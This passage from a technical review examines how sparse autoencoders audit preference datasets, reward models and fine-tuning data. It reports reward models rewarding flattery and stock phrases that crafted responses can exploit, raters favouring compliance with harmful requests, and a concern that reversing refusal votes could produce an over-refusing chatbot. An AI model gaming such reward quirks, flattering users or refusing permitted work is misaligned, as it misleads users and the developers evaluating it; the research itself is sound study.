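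The nearest competing method is Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and colleagues. A language model reads individual preference pairs and proposes principles that could explain the choices. The principles are then clustered, and ranked by having a language model apply them to the data. Movva and colleagues compared ten SAE features with ten of these principles on each of five datasets. After controlling for length, 43 of the 50 SAE features were significant, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When both sets were included in the same regression, 34 features and 21 principles were significant.

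However, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, eight of the principles remained significant in the joint regression and only four of the SAE's features did. The comparison may also favour the SAE, because a language model had to judge which response fitted each principle, while the SAE's features seem to have entered the regression as activations, which avoids any errors in their descriptions. It would be a fairer comparison if the language model also judged the SAE's features from their descriptions.

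Still, measurement is unlikely to explain all of the omissions. None of the principles for LMArena mentioned voters' preference for unsafe responses or for Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). They were mostly general, such as answering the question directly and with specifics. As in the comparisons of chatbots, prompting a language model produced broad statements and the SAE produced narrow ones, and both survived in the joint regression.

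### What the responses let raters express

A dataset's measurable preferences depend heavily on how its makers generate responses. Raters for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets received the same instruction, to start a conversation guided by their values. In PRISM, the two responses mostly differ in style, tone and whether the chatbot engages. For example, one might discuss abortion in detail while the other declines to. In Community Alignment, both responses usually engage but recommend different things, such as luxury versus budget travel, or practical steps versus a change of attitude.

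This is probably because PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, whereas Community Alignment's came from a single model asked for four responses reflecting "diverse values". A developer who wanted to learn how people weigh tradition against novelty would get little from PRISM, however many raters took part. The developer could discover this from the list of latents before collecting votes.

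### Raters who want opposite things

Raters' expressed preferences for direct, relevant answers and for structured formatting recur across the datasets. Earlier studies had found both, so these results mainly show that the method works. Most other preferences are particular to one dataset. The table gives some of the larger or more informative effects, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Property of the response | Effect on win rate | Share of pairs |
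|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Markdown formatting | +19 | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 22% |
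| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

PRISM's raters penalised chatbots that declined to take a position or took one too firmly. They preferred a neutral discussion of several viewpoints.

Because each dataset has its own SAE, the latents can't be compared directly. Movva and colleagues therefore chose a dozen general properties and had an LLM judge label 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets for every property. Flippant jokes raised win rates on Reddit and LMArena but lowered them on HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, whereas the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of it. Developers often combine several such datasets to train one model, and the standard training method can't represent these disagreements. Opposing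 preferences may cancel out, or the model may learn the larger dataset's preference without anyone having chosen it.

The datasets conflict most sharply on refusals. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF reward refusing harmful requests, while LMArena rewards complying with them. Movva and colleagues read the response pairs that most strongly activate the refusal latent and found that refusing was usually right, but LMArena voters chose the other response. The voters also preferred responses with sexual content, even when neither response refused.

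The −31 points are not a measure of bad intentions among voters, though. The latent is active in 16% of pairs, but an LLM judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. The weaker activations presumably include evasive answers and refusals of harmless requests, which voters have good reason to dislike.

The response pairs behind the sustainability effect suggest that raters disliked environmental advice when it was irrelevant to the question. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand clothes to protect the environment. Another, a beginner who wanted to build a website, got advice about web hosts that use renewable energy. The request for "diverse values" may have produced such responses whether or not they suited the question. In another conversation, where sustainability was relevant, a rater praised a suggested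 restaurant in Barcelona for its local and sustainable ingredients. The description of the effect alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the raters don't care about the environment, but 75% of Community Alignment's raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

Irrelevance probably explains most of the effect, but perhaps not all of it, since the effect's size differs significantly between raters of different politics and countries. The SAE can't separate irrelevance from other explanations because it has no access to the prompt. A reward model could learn to mark down sustainability in general, even in answers about insulating a house, where it is relevant. These effects are correlations, but a reward model can learn them even if they don't reflect what raters wanted.

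The effect of uncertainty in HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. Raters presumably wanted an answer when one was available, but a model could learn never to admit ignorance. Earlier research found that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident.

### Changing the votes

A latent also identifies the pairs responsible for a pattern, so a developer can correct them. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs that most strongly activated the refusal latent and reversed the recorded choice, so that the refusing response became the winner. They used the altered data to train a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. When trained on the original data, the model scored 8.9% on the safety questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. Reversing 1,000 pairs raised its accuracy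 to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

This is a large improvement for so few changes, but the safety score is still poor. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists eight open reward models on the same benchmark, all scoring at least 82% on safety. The improvement also doesn't show that fixing the data requires an SAE. Once someone knows that refusals are the problem, a language model could find them directly, and the experiment doesn't compare the two methods. The SAE did reveal the problem, which Inverse Constitutional AI had missed, but another group had found it by prompting language models and clustering their output.

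Reversing votes also replaces the voters' judgement with the developer's. The strongest examples in Movva and colleagues' paper are all requests for sexual or grotesque fiction, and reasonable people disagree about those more than about instructions for violence. Reversing every such vote could produce a chatbot that refuses too readily, and mathematics tests would not reveal the problem.

LMArena also uses its votes to compute Elo ratings for a well-known public ranking of chatbots. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the same 1,000 votes reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places. A model rated 112 points above another is expected to win 66% of their contests. Deleting the votes would have moved the ratings less, because reversing them turns each loss into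 a win. But the shifts show how much a model's rank can depend on whether it answers requests that others refuse.

Some disagreements need no correction, because people simply have different tastes. Community Alignment records which rater cast each vote, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate coefficient $\beta_a$ for each rater $a$ and measure how much the coefficients vary. They assume that the coefficients follow a normal distribution:

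$$\beta_a \sim N(\beta, \tau^2)$$

The feature for prose instead of lists had a mean $\beta$ of −0.37 and a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. Most raters dislike prose, but these figures imply that about 18% prefer it. The least divisive feature, whether a response avoids the subject of food, had a $\tau$ of 0.07.

They then adjusted the prediction for each rater on this one feature and kept the rest of the model the same for everyone. Learning from 16 of a rater's conversations raised AUC on that rater's other conversations by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, and an opaque model that adapts to everything about a rater might achieve more. But the SAE lets the developer choose what to personalise. The developer can give paragraphs to users who prefer them, which is harmless, without adapting to users' politics, which could leave them hearing only what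 they already believe.

### SAEs inside reward models

Besides applying SAEs to preference data, researchers can train one on a reward model's own activations to find out what the model learned. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues briefly tried this in early experiments on two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) reported the first detailed results, from a reward model with seven billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF.

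Riggs and Brinkmann trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on six layers of a reward model. They took the 2,000 pairs of responses whose scores differed most and used a fast approximation to estimate each latent's effect on the scores. They then removed the 300 latents with the largest estimated effects, one at a time, and measured how the scores actually changed. For instance, removing a latent for "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02.

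Many of the influential latents concerned relevance and correct grammar, but others made little sense. The reward model penalized web addresses so heavily that a response containing one could score lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. It gave a correct answer a higher score if the words "Thank you. No problem!" came before and after it. It also rewarded admitting to being wrong and telling users they were right.

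These are real discoveries about the model, because Riggs and Brinkmann wrote new responses to exploit each quirk and the scores changed as predicted. But removing the latents usually closed only part of the gap in scores, so the SAE had not captured the whole mechanism. Latents for film titles and famous people also looked influential, yet adding such names to a response did not have the expected effect. When a reader asked whether someone could have found the same quirks by reading high-scoring responses, Riggs argued that an SAE ought to do better, but nobody had run the comparison.

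Later researchers have mostly built SAEs into new reward models. Zhang and colleagues cut a Llama 3 model off halfway, pass its activation on the final token through an SAE's encoder, and compute the reward as a weighted sum of the latents' activations:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Every score is therefore a sum of contributions from individual latents, and a developer can change what the model rewards by editing a weight. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related latent by a constant, the scores of safe responses to safety questions rose and the other scores barely changed.

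Their largest model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, the highest of the models they list and slightly above GPT-4.1 at 72.3. The score fell to 68.4 when they replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size. Their main results don't include an ordinary reward model made from the same half of Llama, which would show whether the SAE helps or hurts performance. Their two smaller models scored 62.5 and 64.2, below all eight open competitors.

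This model has so far yielded few discoveries. GPT-4o described the latents, and the examples have the expected weights: positive for calculations and ethical considerations, negative for insults and criminal advice. The descriptions can also be imprecise. One of the texts behind "ethical considerations" is a routine offer to answer further questions. If the latent often responds to such offers, the model may be rewarding polite closings rather than ethical considerations. Testing the descriptions' fidelity, as Movva and colleagues do, would help settle this.

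Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, went further towards pure prediction. They selected the 128 latents most disproportionately active in preferred responses and the 128 most disproportionately active in rejected ones. They measured how far a response's activations point in each latent's direction and trained a small network to score responses from these 256 numbers. The table compares this with other inputs to the same kind of network, giving the percentage of pairs in which the network scores the right response higher.

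| Input | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the chosen latents | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Directions of the chosen latents | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| The language model's full activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The latents' activations did slightly better than random directions on two of the three tasks and slightly worse on the third. The full activations did at least as well as anything derived from the SAE, which fits the earlier results on detection. But the SAE's directions had a small advantage when Liu and colleagues used the reward model to filter training data for a chatbot. The chatbot scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than with the full activations, perhaps because the directions are less sensitive to differences between the original data and the chatbot's own responses. This work tests how accurate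 the directions are and provides little evidence about what they mean.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, fall between discovery and prediction. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs concerning safety, trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the activations, and scored each latent by how much more active it was in chosen responses than in rejected ones:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

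Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the latent's total activations on chosen and rejected responses, and $C$ is a constant that keeps rare latents from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top latents for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 that received the highest rating. They used these latents to rank the pairs and found that reversing a small share of the choices made new reward models much less safe, with little effect on ordinary conversation. Removing the lowest-ranked pairs made them safer.

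The 32 latents are therefore useful for finding pairs that matter to safety. But the rating step discards every latent that separates chosen from rejected responses for some other reason. Shi and colleagues regard those latents as spurious patterns, which makes sense for their purpose. Someone auditing the reward model would want to see them first, because they would include a preference for "Thank you. No problem!"

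The top-ranked latent also shows why scores should be checked against examples. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, yet its score is +0.59, which by the formula means it was more active in the chosen responses. Perhaps it is also active on refusals that mention the harmful material.

More recent methods also tend to start from a known fault. *SteerRM* (2026) generates pairs of responses that differ only in format or style, finds the latents that respond to the difference, and suppresses them in an existing reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains chosen latents to represent attributes named in advance, such as length, flattery and confidence. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) is closer to discovery, because it looks for any features that make a reward model's judgments inconsistent when only the wording of a response changes. *Automated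 Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) analyzes preference data to find what language models prefer when they act as raters. Earlier studies of this question picked the factors by hand.

### Auditing the data or the trained model

Developers can audit preference data before training anything to see which patterns a reward model could learn, but this doesn't show which ones a particular model learned. Auditing the model shows what affects its scores, if the audit includes removing latents. But it requires access to the weights, and it doesn't reveal whether a quirk came from the raters, the sampled responses or the language model the reward model was built from.

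Riggs and Brinkmann's reward model was trained on HH-RLHF, which Movva and colleagues later audited, so the model can be roughly compared with its data. Two of the model's quirks have counterparts there. Raters disliked expressions of uncertainty (−14 points), which fits the model's penalty for "I don't know". Responses that failed to acknowledge a user's thanks also did slightly worse (−5 points), which fits its reward for "No problem!". The model seems to have exaggerated this second preference so much that the phrase raises the score of almost any answer, which an audit of the data could not have predicted.

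The reward model's penalty for web addresses comes from the data, but it matches none of the 24 features that Movva and colleagues list for HH-RLHF. Someone who had read about the reward model confirmed the pattern by searching the training pairs for "https://". In 940 pairs it appeared only in the rejected response, and in 199 only in the chosen one. Together these are about 0.7% of the pairs, whereas the rarest of the 24 features occurs in 4%, so an SAE with 32 latents was unlikely to have one for web addresses. The reward model's SAEs had a thousand times as many latents, including several just for the parts of a web address.

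## Can SAE features find faults in training data and help choose what to train on?

The pattern behind the reward model's penalty for web addresses was found only after training. Jiang and colleagues look for such patterns in the data, without knowing what to search for, by finding any two properties that occur together more often than expected, such as a language and frequent emojis, or insults and a religion. A model trained on the data could learn the connection, whether or not its developer wanted that. The search doesn't need a target, as HypotheSAEs does, or a second corpus, as dataset diffing does.

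### Scoring pairs of latents

For every pair of latents $i$ and $j$, the method computes normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), a measure that linguists use to find words that belong together:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of documents that contain latent $i$, and $P(i,j)$ is the share that contain both latents. The numerator compares the actual overlap with the overlap expected if the latents were independent. The denominator scales the result so that it is 1 if the latents only occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together.

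Suppose that in 1,000 texts a latent for Croatian is present in 20, a latent for emojis in 25, and both in 15. If the two were independent, we would expect both in only 0.5 texts, so the overlap is 30 times larger than expected. The NPMI is $\log 30 / (-\log 0.015) = 3.40/4.20$, or about 0.81. Two common latents present in 400 and 500 texts, with both in 300, score only 0.34, because we would expect both in 200 texts by chance.

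Jiang and colleagues also considered a simpler measure, the larger of the two conditional shares, which is 15/20, or 75%, in the Croatian example. This is easier to understand than NPMI, but it doesn't adjust for how common each latent is, so a latent present in 90% of all texts will score about 90% with almost any other latent. NPMI can instead overrate rare latents. Two latents that occur only in the same single text get the maximum score of 1, so the search leaves out very rare latents.

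With 65,536 latents there are about two billion pairs, and most of the high-scoring ones are obvious, such as dogs and pets. To remove these, Jiang and colleagues keep only pairs whose descriptions have dissimilar dense embeddings. A language model also removes latents for grammar and formatting. On real data, they drop pairs that mostly activate on the same or neighbouring tokens, because these are often one concept with two poor descriptions. An analyst then reads texts in which both latents of a remaining pair are active. With so many pairs, some will score highly by chance, so a high score alone is not enough to show that two concepts are linked.

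The filter on descriptions can also discard useful pairs of features. If a dataset's restaurant reviews oddly combined praise for the food with complaints about the waiter, the search might drop that pair because both descriptions are about restaurants.

### Planted patterns and real ones

To test the search, Jiang and colleagues had a language model write ten texts with an unusual combination of properties, and mixed them with 990 texts from the Pile. They used three combinations: Croatian with many emojis, the rules of baseball explained in slang, and conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. The last contains two patterns, because economics appears with both an academic tone and conservative opinions. The high-scoring pairs of dissimilar latents included the planted patterns. As a baseline, they had a language model read all 1,000 texts and list up to ten correlations. Whether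 it found a pattern depended on the order of the texts, even with its randomness set to zero.

They then repeated the test with 10,000 texts. The SAE search recovered the patterns even when only ten of the texts were planted. The language model read the corpus in ten batches of 1,000, and the table shows the number of batches in which it found each pattern.

| Planted pattern | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% | 1% |
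|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Calling the language model "unreliable" understates how well it did here. Pooling its answers from all ten batches would have revealed all four patterns at planting rates of 0.5% and 1%. At 0.2%, or about two planted texts per batch, it would have revealed only one. The SAE search has its clearest advantage with such rare patterns because it counts over the whole corpus at once.

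But the test is also easier for the SAE than real use would be, because Jiang and colleagues knew which pairs they were looking for and picked them out by keyword. For example, they counted a pair as relevant if one description mentioned "Croatian", "Russian" or "Slavic" and the other mentioned emojis or emoticons. An analyst who didn't know the answer would have to spot those pairs among all the other candidates. The language model would give the analyst a shorter list to check, since ten batches produce at most 100 proposals.

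Jiang and colleagues next searched 5,000 internet comments from the CivilComments dataset and 5,000 texts from the Pile. To check a pair, they wrote new descriptions of both latents, had an LLM judge mark 1,000 documents for each description separately, and recomputed the NPMI from the judge's marks. The new scores were generally higher for the SAE's pairs than for pairs the language model proposed, random pairs of latents, or pairs from a correlated topic model, a relative of LDA that lets topics occur together.

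However, a pair with a high verified score may not be worth knowing. One of the language model's best-scoring proposals for the Pile was that medical studies use specialised medical terminology (0.94). The filter on descriptions should keep most pairs of this kind off the SAE's list, but it can't remove all of them. Two latents with misleading descriptions may represent nearly the same thing, and that pair would also get a high verified score.

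In CivilComments, latents for offensive language occurred together with latents for race, gender and religion, and the judge confirmed most of these links. A classifier trained on such comments might learn to treat any mention of a religion as a sign of abuse. To assess that risk, the analyst also needs the share of comments about religion that are offensive and the share of offensive comments that mention religion, because NPMI is the same in both directions. For example, if 200 of 1,000 comments are offensive, 50 mention religion and 40 do both, these shares are 80% and 20%.

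In the Pile, the search linked questions and answers with software, and biographies with category labels. The first pattern comes from Stack Exchange and the second from Wikipedia, two of the Pile's main sources. Jiang and colleagues report that the language model failed to find similar links, but their list of the model's proposals includes several that connect programming with a question-and-answer format, one with a verified score of 0.84. The Pile results show that the SAE search finds true patterns, but not that a language model would miss them.

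### "I hope it is correct"

The most complete case concerns Tulu 3, a chatbot fine-tuned from the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Its training data, which are public, pair prompts with example answers. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 pairs and looked for latents in the prompts that appeared alongside unexpected latents in the answers. They found that prompts with latents for mathematics, lists and the typesetting language LaTeX were paired with answers that had latents for "hope".

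Reading the pairs explained this. Many of the mathematical answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The developers had used another language model to write these answers and had told it to include the sentence as part of the format. It is unclear whether they intended Tulu to learn it.

Jiang and colleagues then used dataset diffing to compare math prompts whose answers contained the sentence with those whose answers did not. They found five features of a prompt that might trigger the sentence, including having several parts and involving a character, as in a word problem about someone buying apples.

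The training data alone can't show which of these features Tulu had picked up, because they tend to occur together. Jiang and colleagues therefore had a language model write new problems that varied the features separately. The problems had two or three numbered parts, a single part, or a single part with its information presented as a list. The last kind makes it possible to distinguish a reaction to lists from a reaction to several questions. Each problem also had a named character, an unnamed character, or no character.

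Tulu had learned to use the sentence when a prompt had several parts and a character. It did so even on coding problems of intermediate difficulty, where the sentence makes little sense as a format. It used the sentence less often on coding problems with one part and no character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chatbot built on the same base model, never used it. So Tulu had associated the sentence partly with the form of a problem, and not only with mathematics.

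This is better evidence than a correlation in the data, because the test measured how the trained model behaved on new prompts. The language-model baseline missed the pattern and mostly proposed ones such as requests for a Python function receiving Python code. But Jiang and colleagues didn't try counting phrases that are common in one kind of answer and rare in others, which is also an easy way to find a fixed sentence. Phrase counts would have helped less with the triggers, since a trigger such as "has a character" doesn't correspond to a fixed phrase.

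The sentence is harmless, and a developer who objected to it could delete it from the answers, much as reversing votes repaired a preference dataset. Jiang and colleagues did not retrain Tulu on corrected data. For faults in a dataset's labels, such as the telltale punctuation that Kantamneni and colleagues found, an ordinary probe did as well as an SAE. But a probe needs a label to predict, and no label in Tulu's data separated answers with the odd sentence from the rest.

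### Choosing examples by the latents they activate

Fine-tuning datasets also contain a lot of repetition. A developer who can train on only a few thousand examples out of 50,000 would like them to be varied, since a model learns little from the tenth request for a pasta recipe that it didn't learn from the first nine. One simple measure of a dataset's variety is the number of different SAE latents that its texts activate. An advantage over measures based on dense embeddings is that the developer can look up which latents are missing, as long as their descriptions are good.

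Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, use this measure to pick examples. They trained a TopK SAE with 131,072 latents on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and counted a latent as active only if its activation exceeded 10. Their first algorithm, SAE-GreedSelect, sorts the examples from longest instruction to shortest, then goes down the list and keeps each example that activates at least one latent that no example kept so far has activated. If the list runs out before the subset is full, the algorithm clears its record of activated latents and goes through the remaining examples again.

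Suppose the longest instruction activates latents 1, 2, 3 and 4, the next activates 2 and 3, and the shortest activates 4 and 5. GreedSelect keeps the first, skips the second, and keeps the third because latent 5 is new. If the developer wants three examples, GreedSelect adds the second on the next pass. Sorting by length strongly influences the selection because the algorithm doesn't compare examples by how many new latents they add.

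The second algorithm, SAE-SimScale, is for larger subsets and keeps an example if its latents overlap less than 80% with those already covered. The published rule divides the overlap by the number of latents covered so far. That total soon far exceeds the number of latents in any single example, so the rule as written would accept nearly everything and return the longest instructions. The actual code may divide by something else.

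Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on subsets of two instruction datasets, Alpaca (52,000 examples) and WizardLM (70,000). They compared their algorithms with four others. One takes the longest instructions, and another takes the longest responses. A third, InsTag, has a language model tag each instruction with its purposes and keeps examples that add new tags. The fourth keeps an example if its dense embedding has a low enough cosine similarity to those of the examples already chosen. IFEval is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword three times. The table shows the percentage of these instructions that the resulting models followed.

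| Subset | Longest instructions | Longest responses | Tags | Dense embeddings | GreedSelect | SimScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 29.4 | 30.1 | 29.4 | 31.4 | 38.6 | 34.7 |
| Alpaca, 3,000 | 40.4 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 34.3 | 40.9 | 40.4 |
| Alpaca, 5,000 | 39.1 | 33.7 | none left | 36.9 | 37.4 | 41.1 |
| WizardLM, 1,000 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 36.8 | 35.7 | 36.0 | 38.7 |
| WizardLM, 3,000 | 40.2 | 37.5 | 42.0 | 40.2 | 47.4 | 40.4 |
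| WizardLM, 5,000 | 42.5 | 39.7 | 43.3 | 42.8 | 43.3 | 44.7 |

One of the SAE algorithms has the best score in every row, and 3,000 examples chosen by GreedSelect did slightly better than all 70,000 in WizardLM (46.8). The gap was larger on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges a chatbot's answers against those of a reference model. After a correction for length, the model trained on 5,000 WizardLM examples from GreedSelect won 22.8% of comparisons, compared with 9.6% when the examples were chosen using dense embeddings and 7.0% when the longest responses were chosen.

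The column for the longest instructions is the most informative comparison, because both SAE algorithms start from the same sorted list. Over the six rows, GreedSelect beat it by an average of 2.9 points and SimScale beat it by 2.3, but the advantage varies from nine points to below zero. Some of this variation must be noise, because elsewhere in the paper GreedSelect's score for 1,000 Alpaca examples is 35.1 instead of 38.6, a difference larger than the average advantage. The main comparison also lacks a random subset, so it doesn't show how much any of these methods improves on random selection.

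Length is also a problem for the measure of variety. On Alpaca, the number of latents a text activates correlates with its length at 0.92. Yang and colleagues use this to explain why training on the longest responses works well, since long responses contain more features to learn. But the number of different words would also rise with length, so the correlation doesn't show that latents are the right thing to count. A developer comparing the variety of two datasets should at least use the same number of tokens from each.

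### Adding quality

Variety alone can lead to strange choices, because a garbled example may well activate latents that nothing else does. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, combine coverage of latents with a quality score for each example. Leaving out some weights and a small constant, their method looks for the subset $S$ that maximises

$$F(S) = \sum_f \Big( \sum_{i \in S} \omega_i z_{if} \Big)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

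where $z_{if}$ is the activation of latent $f$ on example $i$, and $\omega_i$ is larger for better examples. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, each further example with the same latent adds less. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and activations and weights of 1, the first adds 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. A fourth recipe is therefore worth less than a first poem, unless the poem is very bad.

Their SAE is a Matryoshka SAE, trained to reconstruct the input from its first 1,024 latents alone, from its first 4,096, and from all 16,384. The early latents tend to be broad and the later ones specific. An example that activates a specific latent also gets some credit for the broader latents that usually activate with it. The quality score favours short examples, so the method limits how many examples of each length it selects.

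Cui and colleagues chose 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tulu 3 data and fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on them. The table gives an average over nine benchmarks. Six have checkable answers, and a language model judges the responses in the other three. QDIT and MIG both balance quality against variety, QDIT using dense embeddings and MIG using tags from a language model.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
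|---|---|---|---|
| All 939,000 examples | 44.7 | 57.2 | 56.5 |
| Random 50,000 | 43.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| QDIT | 45.0 | 56.8 | 60.4 |
| MIG | 45.3 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| H-MSAE | 46.3 | 58.2 | 61.6 |

The SAE method scored highest at every model size, beating a random subset by 2.6 to 4.3 points. The largest gap is doubtful because something probably went wrong in the run that trained the 8B model on a random subset. That model scored 66.7 on a general knowledge test, while the 4B model trained on a random subset scored 71.7 and every other 8B model scored at least 77.5. The SAE method's lead over MIG is small but fairly consistent, averaging between 0.6 and 1.6 points on four models when Cui and colleagues repeated the training three times.

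### Is it the latents or the variety?

These results could have three explanations. The latents may capture differences that matter for training and that other representations miss. Any reasonable method of choosing varied examples might work equally well. Or the benefit might come mostly from the quality scores and the control of length, with variety adding little.

Cui and colleagues give a theoretical argument that quality and variety in training examples both help. Under assumptions about how examples affect a model, the expected improvement from a small amount of training is a constant plus two terms. One term grows with the average quality of the examples, and the other grows with how widely their effects on the model differ. Cui and colleagues present this as motivation for the method, not a guarantee. Nobody has shown that examples that activate different latents push a model's weights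 in different directions.

Their measurements suggest that quality accounts for much of the gain over random selection. Their subset averages 4.99 on the scorer's own quality scale, compared with 3.85 for a random subset. They measured variety by the effective rank of the dense embeddings, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the texts vary. It was 158 for their subset, 156 for the random one and 149 for MIG's. A random sample of a varied dataset is already varied, so the SAE seems mainly to prevent the loss of variety that comes with choosing for quality.

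When Cui and colleagues removed parts of the method on the 1.7B model, the average fell from 46.8 to 45.4 without quality scores, to 45.7 without length limits and to 45.1 without either. It fell to 45.9 without the credit for broader latents, which suggests that the structure among the latents helps. But the ablation doesn't include a version that replaces the latents with dense embeddings while keeping the same quality scores, length limits and diminishing returns, which would be needed to isolate what the SAE adds.

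*Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage in LLM Post-training* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this comparison. Its method selects training examples for models that process both images and text. It first groups the examples with an ordinary dense autoencoder, then chooses within each group using the latents of a TopK SAE. Each time it selects an example with a given latent, it gives that latent less weight in later choices. The table shows performance with 10% of one dataset, as a percentage of performance with all of it.

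| Selection | Relative performance |
|---|---|
| Random | 95.3 |
| Dense groups, random choice within them | 97.7 |
| SAE latents, no groups | 101.4 |
| Both | 102.1 |

The SAE accounts for most of the improvement, and its subset did better than the full dataset. But the two middle rows differ in how they select examples as well as in representation. The dense version ensures that every group is represented and then picks at random, while the SAE version evaluates every choice. If the SAE version also kept the full method's quality score, part of its lead comes from that score. A dense version that picked each example for its distance from those already chosen would be a fairer comparison. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) applies the same kind of selection to images without text, using SAE latents to score how well a subset covers common and rare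 features.

There is also evidence that the latents don't have to mean anything relevant. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) select for prominence more than for variety. They rank latents by how strongly and steadily they activate across a dataset, take the top four and one chosen at random, and keep the 100 examples that activate these five most strongly. Qwen3 8B trained on 100 Alpaca examples chosen this way won 13.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 12.0% when trained on a random 100 and 12.2% when trained on the full dataset. Two selection methods without an SAE did better, at 14.8% and 15.6%. With Llama 3.1 8B and another dataset, the SAE method beat both, but its win rate was 0.95% on 300 prompts, or about three wins.

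The same four latents ranked highest in both datasets. The published descriptions of three are "possessive 's", "numbers after quotes" and "quotation marks followed by numbers", and the fourth has none. Swift and Psounis could check only one of these descriptions against example texts, and it didn't clearly fit. It is hard to see why examples rich in such features would teach a model to follow instructions, so the small gain over random selection may have come from something else these examples share. In reward models, random directions did about as well as the activations of chosen latents, and they would be an easy control for data selection too.

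Selection time may matter more to a developer than the explanation. Cui and colleagues' procedure needed no descriptions of latents and chose their 50,000 examples in 7 hours and 22 minutes. Training the SAE and encoding the examples took just over five minutes of that, and dense embeddings and quality scores took nearly all the rest. MIG took 36 and a half hours, most of it spent having a language model write tags. When Cui and colleagues dropped the quality scores, their time fell to about 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the 8B model still scored 60.5, about the same as with MIG.

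## Do SAE activations work as embeddings for grouping and searching documents?

Grouping and searching documents, like choosing varied training examples, require a measure of how similar two texts are. A dense embedding gives one overall similarity, which mostly reflects subject matter. Two reviews of the same soup lie close together even if one is sarcastic and the other polite. An analyst who wants to group reviews by tone can't simply leave the soup out of the comparison, because no single number in the embedding represents it. With an SAE, the analyst can choose which latents to compare, such as those for tone.

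### Editing a search query

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) were among the first to train SAEs on text embeddings. They embedded the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers, and trained separate TopK SAEs for each field. Most latents represented scientific subjects, from broad to very narrow, but some responded to humorous writing or to criticism of a theory.

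They also found that latents form "feature families", in which a broad latent is active on many of the same papers as several narrower ones. In astronomy, a family might consist of a latent for galaxies and others for spiral galaxies, dwarf galaxies and galaxy mergers. To find families, they counted how often each pair of latents was active on the same paper, adjusted for how common the latents were, and dropped weak links. They then kept the strongest links that connected the latents without forming a loop, and pointed each link from the more common latent to the rarer one. A family is a latent at the top of the resulting tree and all the latents below it.

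Families typically had five to seven members. With the two smaller astronomy SAEs, the narrow latents appeared with their broad latent about 11 times as often as with one another, as expected in a hierarchy. In machine learning the ratio was only 2.4 to 3.5, and with the largest SAE it was 1.2, so the families there were much less distinct.

To change what a search returns, O'Neill and colleagues edit the query's activations. Suppose an astronomer asks how to measure distances to galaxies and gets too many papers about supernovae. She could set the supernova latent $i$ to zero and raise a latent $j$ for gravitational lensing to some value $\lambda$. This amounts to subtracting one direction from the query's embedding $q$ and adding another:

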